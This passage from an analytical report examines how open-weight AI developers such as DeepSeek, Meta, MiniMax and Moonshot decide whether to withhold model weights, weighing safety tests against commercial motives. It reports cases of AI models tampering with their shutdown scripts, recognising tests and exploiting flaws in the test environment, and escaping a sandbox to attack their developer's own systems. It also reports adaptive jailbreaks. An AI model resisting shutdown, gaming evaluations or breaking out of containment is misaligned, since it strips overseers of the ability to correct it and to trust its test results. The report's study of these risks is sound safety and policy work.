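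Filtering can also leave developers with new material to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues, several of them from EleutherAI, published their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld the documents they had filtered out.

### Have tests changed decisions?

Testing contributed to OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025 and to Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, and both developers then published the weights. No open developer seems to have permanently withheld a finished model's weights after publicly reporting that the model had failed a test of dangerous capabilities.

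A missing test has affected releases more than a bad result has. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back one with 34 billion. Meta explained in the accompanying paper that it had not had enough time to red-team this version, meaning to have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Its size cannot have been the worry, since Meta published a model twice as large on the same day.

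Meta never released the general-purpose 34-billion-parameter model, but in August 2023 it published Code Llama, which included a version of that size made by training the withheld model further on computer code. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because it had not run a toxicity test. Both companies treated testing as a condition of release, but neither case shows what they would have done if a model had failed.

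Testing probably has more influence than public cases show. A developer whose model does badly can retrain it, offer only hosted access or drop the project without announcing anything. Tests can also affect how a developer builds a model. OpenAI reduced the biology data for gpt-oss before it had a model to evaluate, though this had little effect.

Another reason for the lack of failures is that developers behind the leaders can easily pass the marginal-risk test, since a weaker model rarely adds much risk when a stronger open model is already available. Inkling was in this position, and gpt-oss was close to it. The baseline for gpt-oss rose while OpenAI was testing, as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. The test is only really demanding for the developer of the strongest open model. Z.ai was nearer to that position with GLM-5.3, but it only delayed the weights. A written rule such as DeepSeek's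 system of risk tiers could make developers more likely to withhold weights by fixing the consequences before the results come in.

Many developers may not test what their models can do after tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of text models from 2025, each from a different organisation. As of October 2025, only OpenAI had reported such tests, though six of the ten organisations mentioned selecting training data for safety. The other developers may have run tests that they did not report, and Thinking Machines has since described its own.

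### Developers as judges of their own models

One objection to this testing is that the developer wants to publish the model and chooses the tests, the models for comparison and the score that counts as dangerous. It can also make a model look safe by not trying hard to bring out its most dangerous abilities.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and recommend improvements because, it says, repeating the fine-tuning would have taken too many resources. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of the protocol test that had overestimated performance, and added training data aimed at the skill the test measured. METR considered all six of its most urgent recommendations at least partly addressed.

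The review was narrow, though. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The early results it showed METR came from fine-tuning o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

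METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classifying a model as High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and the company replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not whether the company would have stopped the release at a particular score.

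Defenders of self-assessment can argue that nobody else could have done the work as well. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which outside testers don't have, so they probably came closer to the worst case than an independent group with a small budget would have. Thinking Machines went further than OpenAI in one respect by letting four organisations test its models directly before release. But it chose the organisations and summarised their findings itself, so readers still depend on its account.

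Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the fine-tuning and show that the developer was wrong, which closed models do not allow. This gives a developer that cares about its reputation a reason to test honestly. But the check comes too late to stop a release. For example, CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights.

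Independent testing would also leave some uncertainty. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model, but only as a hosted service.

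## Under what written rules do open-weight companies withhold models?

A test of dangerous capabilities can settle whether to publish a model only if the developer has decided what result would stop the release. OpenAI did not reveal its threshold for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines has not chosen one yet. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek partly explained what would stop a release when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could affect large numbers of people. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy is the first such Chinese policy designed for open weights.

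A written rule lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. But DeepSeek wrote this policy, applies it and can change it, so withholding a model under it would be self-censorship rather than compliance with a law.

### Four risks and two kinds of release

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, for example because it copies itself or improves its own abilities.

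In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to a report from the technology site Zhidongxi (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so. DeepSeek distinguishes between the two, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

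The answer to the third question depends on whether people use the model through DeepSeek's hosted service or download it. DeepSeek's external filters do not come with downloaded weights, so the company assesses the two separately and leaves the filters out when it tests a model it proposes to open. A model could therefore pass the assessment for hosted use but fail the one for download.

Testing without filters is more realistic than testing the hosted product, but it is a weaker test than adversarial fine-tuning. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek removing the external filters and testing again, but does not describe it training the model to stop refusing. If DeepSeek removes only the filters, refusals could hide what its models can do, as they did in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

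### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but behind the closed frontier | Compare the risk with the company's red lines, apply safeguards strictly, test without filters, consider a staged release, and get a committee's explicit approval |
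| L3 | At or beyond the closed frontier | Show a safety margin below the red lines, record it internally, and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each risk area rather than one for overall ability, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is exceptional at hacking but mediocre at most other things can therefore reach L3 for cyberattacks alone, and ChinaTechNews reports that an L3 rating in one area is enough to trigger the strictest conditions.

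A red line marks an outcome the company will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a company draws a red line at a model that can attack a well-defended network on its own. A model that still needs an expert's help at several stages leaves some margin, but one that needs only a single hint leaves very little, especially since users may find better ways to prompt or train it after release.

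DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Some judgement is unavoidable because no test score corresponds exactly to a catastrophe, but relying on judgement also lets DeepSeek decide how much margin is enough after it has seen the results.

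At L2, DeepSeek must give priority to safeguards that still work after release. This matters because some of the measures it lists for open weights, such as licence terms and a model card (the document that describes a model's design, tests and limits), only influence people who want to behave responsibly. DeepSeek also filters its training data, and that protection could last longer if the filtering removes dangerous knowledge thoroughly. Staged release might help too, but the company only has to consider it.

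DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), its options include pausing the release, using a different version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability. The policy also allows DeepSeek to withhold a model permanently.

### Who decides at DeepSeek

A new AI science and technology ethics committee gives the approvals at L2 and L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary.

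The committee gives safety and legal staff a formal role in the decision, but it also includes people responsible for products and management, who may have commercial reasons to publish a model or keep it for paying customers. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. That should make it harder for a release team to choose easy tests, although all the teams still work for the same company.

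DeepSeek will state in each model card that it has assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. This is more than most open developers disclose. However, a model that the committee rejects would have no public model card, so outsiders may never learn whether the policy has stopped a release.

刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. The policy is too new to have a record on this. The best evidence would be if DeepSeek offered a strong model through its own service but declined to release its weights, and gave a reason that outsiders could check.

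### How the tiers would treat DeepSeek V4 Pro

Eight days before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI released *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of one of DeepSeek's open-weight models. DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for the evaluation. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. An evaluator may still want repeat business from a client, but these results are not especially flattering.

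Concordia AI compared the model with an earlier version of V4 Pro, two other Chinese open models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the four areas in DeepSeek's policy, treating chemical and biological risks separately. 范 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area.

The model could still help users find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a real online target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology measures, and Concordia AI thought the model might help people solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It was worse than its predecessor at manipulating people covertly, and its attempts were easier to spot.

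The most widely reported result came from a test of whether the model would resist being shut down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases, and in 12% with DeepSeek's external safeguards switched on. Concordia AI also tried adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps revising a prompt to get around a model's safety training. These lowered the model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. The external safeguards raised its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

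The shutdown result should be read with caution because V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, particularly in this part of the evaluation, and sometimes looked up answers or exploited flaws in the test environment. The model also had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long, so rewriting a script in a test is far from escaping human control.

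Instructions can greatly change such results. Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, had earlier tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. According to Blanco (2026), in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of trials when it was only warned that it would be stopped, and in 2% to 2.56% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The two headline figures are almost the same, but they do not confirm each other because they come from different models and tests.

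Under DeepSeek's later policy, these results would probably have made V4 Pro an L1 model in every area, because at least one open model was stronger in each. DeepSeek could then have published the weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. But V4 Pro tampered with its shutdown script more than three times as often without external safeguards as with them. This result concerns the model's tendencies, whereas the tiers are based mainly on capabilities. DeepSeek evaluates both, but dangerous tendencies would not move a weak model into a higher tier. They could stop its release only under the general rule against unacceptable risk.

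Concordia AI similarly warned that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk in use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), businesses that run the model on their own machines therefore have to supply their own protection.

The evaluation of V4 Pro probably did not measure the worst case either, because Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not alter its weights. The evaluation was incomplete by the standard of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, in which Tse and colleagues call for audits with full access to an open model's weights and regard adversarial fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before release.

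### MiniMax M4 and the other Chinese developers

MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, has gone beyond publishing a policy and restricted a model, the 2.7-trillion-parameter M4, which it launched in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that MiniMax limited some capabilities in the public version and will provide them separately to a few Chinese research institutions that meet its compliance requirements.

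The company based this on what it saw during training and testing. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of open-source code. It also combined several flaws to escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs), gain greater privileges on an outside machine, and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax responded by strengthening its internal security.

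These are more concrete reasons than most developers give. The attack on MiniMax's own infrastructure is particularly persuasive, because a company gains little from admitting a weakness in its defences unless it wants to show how powerful its model is. But the findings don't show how much M4 can do that other models can't. Ma does not name the cryptographic schemes, and a scheme can pass peer review without anyone relying on it to protect important data.

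It is also unclear whether MiniMax withheld any weights. Ma lists MiniMax among the companies delaying the release of weights, but mentions only restricted capabilities when describing M4. If people can download M4's weights, the restriction is much weaker, because they might train the missing capabilities back in.

Z.ai had given security partners early access to GLM-5.3. MiniMax chose only research institutions in China. A purely defensive plan would include some programmers outside China, because people all over the world maintain and use open-source code. The restriction resembles a proposal Chinese legal experts discussed in May to limit the most sensitive models to domestic use, so MiniMax may have been responding to expected regulation as well as to the test results.

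Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new safety restrictions to reduce misuse, but gives no details of what they restrict or when. The restrictions could apply only to hosted services, not to open weights. Alibaba has continued to publish models. TechNode reported on 4 December that the company had openly released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller model that accepts several kinds of input.

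### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues make more general recommendations for any developer of open models near the frontier. They divide models into three zones by risk. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if users remove its safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or by offering a hosted service while it assesses the weights. If a model crosses a red line, it falls in the red zone, and the developer should suspend or postpone the release until it has evaluated the model again.

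Their red lines come from the same general framework that DeepSeek refers to. But Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should reach a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer can no longer filter requests or exclude users. They consider four things together:

- the settings in which people will use the model;
- the people or failures that might cause harm;
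- the capability that a well-resourced user could get from the model by fine-tuning it;
- how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two competent reviewers could reach different answers. Under this approach, a model's danger can change even if the model stays the same. For example, a hacking tool poses less risk once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find.

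DeepSeek and the framework differ on loss of control. DeepSeek makes it one of the four risks that can stop a release. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their discussion of risks specific to open models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they would add it if such evidence appeared. Concordia AI's own results for V4 Pro may be early evidence, since the model tampered with the shutdown script much more often without the safeguards that only a host can enforce. But this was one artificial test, and the model may have noticed that it was being tested, so the result doesn't settle the question.

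### Meta's framework

Meta published its written rule, the Frontier AI Framework, well before either of these, in February 2025. Under it, Meta looked for catastrophic outcomes that a model might help someone achieve through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. If a model would give significant help towards such an outcome, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable one, Meta would stop developing it. Senior leaders made these decisions.

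The word "uniquely" calls for a comparison with existing tools, as the marginal-risk test does. But Meta tied its thresholds to the harm itself, not to the score of the strongest open model. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's later Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | Must the developer withhold the weights? |
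|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy, 2026 | Capability compared with existing models, followed by red lines | An internal committee at L2 and L3 | Yes, at L3 without a safety margin, or at any tier if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework, 2026 | Red lines, adjusted for the greater exposure of open weights | The developer | Recommended when a model crosses a red line |
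| Meta's framework, 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Senior leaders | Yes, until safeguards reduce the risk |

In all three cases the developer judges whether a model has met the condition, so even the compulsory rules depend on the developer's honesty. Outsiders can check the most under DeepSeek's policy, because anyone can compare two published models on the same test. But the comparison creates a problem that the other two rules largely avoid.

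### A threshold that moves with each release

DeepSeek's reference points rise whenever someone publishes a stronger model. Suppose a test measures hacking skill from 0 to 100, and the strongest open model scores 60 while the closed frontier is at 80. The example below uses invented scores for four new models, each from a developer that uses DeepSeek's tiers.

| New model | Its score | Strongest open model before release | Closed frontier | Tier |
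|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| B | 69 | 70 | 80 | L1 |
| C | 82 | 70 | 90 | L2 |
| D | 81 | 82 | 90 | L1 |

Model A beats the best open model, so its developer needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once model A's weights are public, the open reference rises to 70. Model B is almost as capable as model A but passes at L1. A closed developer then raises the frontier to 90, so model C only has to meet the L2 conditions, though it would have been L3 before. After model C is published, model D passes at L1.

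At the start, model D's score of 81 would have put it in L3, and its developer would have had to show a safety margin. By the end, model D needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval, although its hacking ability is the same. A model that exactly equalled the reference would still be L2, because L1 covers only weaker models. But that rule provides little protection, because the difference between 81 and 82 is smaller than the error in many tests.

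Model D's developer need not have published any of the earlier models. If a company with no safety policy had released an open model scoring 82 on the first day, model D would have qualified for L1 immediately. One careless developer can therefore reduce the scrutiny that all the others apply under such a rule.

Developers have good reasons to let the threshold move. If anyone can already download a model that scores 82, an attacker gains almost nothing from one that scores 81. Withholding the second model would send legitimate users to a less cautious developer without making the public safer. Developers can also compare two models far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Setting a fixed limit would require that estimate, and a developer that set the limit too low might withhold harmless models for years.

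This argument holds only if two models with similar scores are substitutes, and they may not be. Suppose model C needs a cluster of expensive chips and model D runs on a single machine. Tse and colleagues distinguish professional teams and well-resourced actors from skilled developers who have only one machine. Model D would give those developers a capability they could not use before, even though it scores a point lower than model C. Models with similar scores may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how many languages they work in. DeepSeek could consider such differences in its assessment, but comparing capabilities would not reveal them.

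Small steps accumulate under this rule, as they do under the marginal-risk test. In the example, the strongest open model improves from 60 to 82 in two releases. Because nobody can recall published weights, the open reference rarely falls. If the committee was wrong to approve model A, every later model of similar strength still becomes easier to release.

DeepSeek's rules partly address this. According to 程, the company records a release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, and the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. It can also refuse to publish a model in any tier if the remaining risk is unacceptable. These provisions could stop model D, but the red-line analysis, which would show how close model D is to an unacceptable outcome, becomes compulsory only at L2.

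DeepSeek could correct this and keep the comparison by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed score, even if a stronger open model exists. The periodic reviews that Tse and colleagues recommend would also help. A review might even justify raising the threshold if software makers had learned to repair flaws faster or laboratories had become better at screening orders for dangerous DNA. DeepSeek's references rise whenever a stronger model appears, even if those defences have not improved.

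## How much of the withholding is commercial?

DeepSeek's rules are strictest for its most capable models, which are also the ones it could charge the most for. A company would keep its best model on its own servers if it were worried about misuse or if it only wanted to sell access, so withholding that model is weak evidence of either motive.

Commey describes a developer's own interest as π − χJ, where π is the profit from a given kind of release, J is its expected harm, and χ is the share of that harm that falls on the developer, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The developer gains by withholding a model whenever P + χH is greater than zero, where P is the extra profit from withholding it and H is the extra harm from releasing it.

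For a leading model, P and H are usually both positive. If P is 10 and χH is 3, the company withholds the model, but it would do so even if it cared nothing about harm. We can infer its motive only when just one of the two terms gives it a reason to withhold. The company is probably being cautious if it would profit more from releasing the model, and probably protecting its income if the model adds almost no risk.

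### Private incentives to withhold or release

Controlled access brings the developer subscription revenue, makes users dependent on it, and gives it usage data and power over products that other companies build on the model. Commey points out that these benefits remain even if withholding improves nobody's security, so a developer may withhold more than is good for the public.

Commercial incentives can also favor release. Open release can spread a model widely, establish it as a technical standard, and lead other companies to build tools and services for it. It can also undercut a rival's paid product. Most of the harm from misuse falls on other people, and weak liability law means the developer pays for little of it.

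Which incentive is stronger depends on how the company makes money. A company that sells hosted access loses customers when others can host the same model, whereas a cloud provider can profit whoever hosts it by renting out the machines that run it. A developer's release policy can therefore change when its business changes, even if its view of the risks stays the same.

### Observations that separate the motives

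| What the developer does | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access to everyone at once | It sees little danger in supervised use, and wants revenue | A cautious developer may trust its filters and monitoring |
| Publishes the weights after a closed rival overtakes the model | Profit | The developer may have used the time for testing |
| Publishes the weights after an open rival overtakes the model | Either motive | Market value and marginal risk fall together |
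| Publishes the test result that stopped a release | Caution | A warning about a model's power also advertises it |
| Lets anyone download the weights but charges large hosting companies | Profit | The same licence may also forbid harmful uses |

When a rival releases a better closed model, the developer's older model loses paying customers, but attackers don't gain a model they can run without supervision. The older model's commercial value therefore falls, while the marginal risk of publishing it stays much the same. A better open model from a rival lowers both the commercial value and the marginal risk.

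Published test results would be the strongest evidence of caution. But no open developer seems to have permanently withheld a finished model after reporting a failed test, so any judgment has to rely mostly on the other observations.

### Meta's turn from open release

Meta was long the most prominent advocate of open release. In a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, and he expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them. According to Commey, Meta reported that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, and acknowledged that wide adoption would benefit Meta too.

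In an interview that April, Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made open release irresponsible. Meta had little to gain from selling access at the time, so commercial interest alone does not explain this reservation.

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which had almost 2 trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta never released Behemoth, most likely because it was not good enough. Press reports over the following months cited disappointing results. A company holding the model back for profit would have sold hosted access to it, but Meta did not, and it did not publicly name a dangerous capability either.

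On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The same day, he wondered aloud to investors whether publishing very large models, which few outsiders could run, mainly helped competitors. He gave both a safety reason and a commercial reason for withholding models, but did not indicate how much each mattered.

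Meta then began selling access to its models. It launched its Muse series in April 2026 with a closed model, and has since opened some of the series.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights, as of late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Published on 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | August | Published at launch |
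| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed, with no announced plan to publish |

In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta called the Wonder models its most capable and immediately offered them to paying customers. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Muse Wonder is available through a programming interface and Meta's coding tool, while the stronger Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of that tool. Meta would not tell Fried whether it planned to release any of the models openly, though its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said the company was "still committed to open source".

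Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that, according to Wang, Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. Under this standing practice, Wonder would stay closed whatever its tests had found. Regional law is a poor explanation for weights that Meta withholds everywhere, although the company had earlier excluded the EU from some Llama licences.

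Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 three days after launching Wonder. By then, several open models were also ahead of it in some respects. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that in Meta's own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test, against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 also did better, but Muse Spark Open beat all three on a test of software tool use. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places it overall above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The model had therefore lost much of its value as a product and probably added little risk, so the timing fits both commercial and safety motives.

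Muse Spark 1.3 is a better test of whether Meta's motive is commercial. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports Wang's claim in September that it was ahead of every current Chinese model. If so, releasing it openly then would have made the best open model more capable, and a cautious company would have had reason to wait. That reason will largely disappear once other open models match it. If Meta still withholds version 1.3 then, profit will be the more likely explanation.

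Meta's preparation of Muse Spark Open provides some evidence of caution. The company gave the model additional safety training because users would run it without Meta's filters. Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. Meta also said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had met the company's internal thresholds for release, citing results in the model card. A full evaluation report was still to come. But a company that fears scandal would take the same steps, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

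Zuckerberg's view of safety makes the closure of Wonder harder to defend as a precaution. Mion's *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (2026) reports that he argued against concentrating AI power in a few hands in an August 2026 essay. According to 腾讯科技's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), he considers this concentration dangerous even if the AI itself is safe, and sees open models as a check on it. Kitson reports that he later suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but Meta now does the same with Wonder.

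Meta's main motive for keeping Wonder closed is probably commercial, since it hasn't tied the closure to any particular test result and now earns money from access it used to give away. Meta could reply that it still provides a check by opening strong models a few months later. But a commercial motive can also explain why it opened version 1.2. Lambert observes that companies adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta could expect to win many users with a model it no longer needed to sell.

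### Alibaba, Mistral and xAI

Many companies publish smaller or older models and sell their best. Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that OpenAI and Google do this too. OpenAI's gpt-oss was one such release. The practice resembles giving out free samples to attract paying customers. The models a company can charge most for are not always the most dangerous, so withholding them does not reliably limit harm.

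Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025, including one with 235 billion parameters, but offered Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion, only as a hosted service. Moonshot had already published Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, that July, so size alone was no reason for caution. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, can earn money from customers who rent its machines to run open Qwen models, and keep the flagship for those who will pay more.

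Alibaba may have had a private safety concern about Qwen3-Max, but commercial motives are enough to explain why it withheld the model's weights. It has continued to publish the weights of other models, and Riley lists Qwen3.8 among the Chinese open models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding.

The French company Mistral has tried several arrangements, and they are easier to explain as experiments in pricing than as responses to danger:

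- In February 2024 it sold access to its first Mistral Large model without publishing the weights.
- That July it let anyone download Mistral Large 2 for research, but required a paid licence for commercial use.
- In May 2025 it kept Mistral Medium 3 closed, although this was its middle tier.
- In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under a licence that permits commercial use.

A paid commercial licence stops law-abiding companies from using a model without paying, but does almost nothing to stop a criminal who has downloaded the file. A company concerned mainly with danger also seems unlikely to close a middle-tier model and then open its larger one seven months later.

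Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. On 17 October, Lambert wrote that its weights were not yet available and listed it among models whose developers were still in the process of releasing them. Four days later, Kitson described the model as released but did not make clear whether people could download it. A gap of a few days between announcing the model and publishing its weights would be an ordinary delay.

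Elon Musk's company xAI has tied the release of its model weights to its product cycle. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. In February 2025, Musk said xAI would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months. xAI released the weights that August, about a year after launching Grok 2, by which time it had also launched Grok 4. Musk then promised to open Grok 3 in about six months.

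A rule like this protects revenue by design, because each model becomes free only when customers have something better to buy. It may also reduce marginal risk, since other developers have usually published stronger models by then, but the rule doesn't require that they have, or that the model pass a test. Even if xAI opened Grok 3 on time, its open models were no longer close to the best by October 2026. According to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one if Meta and the American start-up Reflection had not announced new models that week.

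### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (reports that give 17 July probably follow Beijing time) and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. It probably gained little from exclusive sales in that period. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

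At least part of the delay was plausibly for preparation, because outside companies needed software that could run such a large model. One of them, Modal, worked with Moonshot so that it could offer K3 on the day the weights came out, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. 月之暗面's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot's Chinese announcement of the weights, gives reasons for choosing openness but does not mention a safety reason for the wait.

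Moonshot took almost two weeks to release its weights and cited no danger. A month later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability. The length of Z.ai's delay is therefore weak evidence of caution, and support for its stated reason has to come from what the company did during those two weeks.

Most people could not run K3 even with the published weights. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. By contrast, Meta says two linked desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open. A small company that wants K3 will usually have to rent it, and at least ten companies other than Moonshot soon offered it.

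Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Krywko that publishing weights let Moonshot use computing power that others had already bought. Chan thinks US limits on chip exports to China make this strategy more attractive, though they do not fully explain it. Moonshot can keep selling its own subscriptions while other companies offer K3 to customers Moonshot could not serve.

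Moonshot also found a way to charge for K3, a model that anyone can download. Companies can use K3 freely for internal work or build it into their products. But a company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in twelve months. 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing deals with some smaller cloud companies and was seeking up to 30% of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not agreed how to measure K3 use.

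If a host charged Moonshot's own price of about $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot about $4.50 without it paying for the computing. K3's size also helps, because the few companies able to host it are easy to find, whereas thousands of private users would not be.

A strong release can also hurt rivals. 钛媒体's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* reports that on the day Moonshot launched K3, shares in Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, fell by 28.49% and shares in MiniMax by 15.62%. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the falls show how much a better competing model can lower a rival's share price, but not how much publishing the weights adds to that effect. They also don't show that Moonshot intended to hurt its rivals.

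Moonshot had some reason to hesitate. On 22 July, five days before it published the weights, the US Treasury Secretary said he was considering putting the company on a trade blacklist. The same day, a White House technology official accused it of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied this and published the weights on the date it had given. A blacklisting could still make it much harder for Moonshot to collect money from American cloud companies.

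### Charging for open weights

Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a similar condition. Riley reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, though Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month. Developers may adapt the model or include it in their own software without paying. As a precaution against harm, the licence also prohibits use in the military and in critical infrastructure, but this only stops people who respect licences.

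Such terms weaken the commercial case for withholding, because a developer can publish a model and still earn money from the largest companies that host it. 钛媒体's *免费的代价* describes open licences as becoming a way to charge, with Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each taking a different route abroad. If charging through licences works, more developers will be able to afford open release, and a decision to withhold will be stronger evidence of caution.

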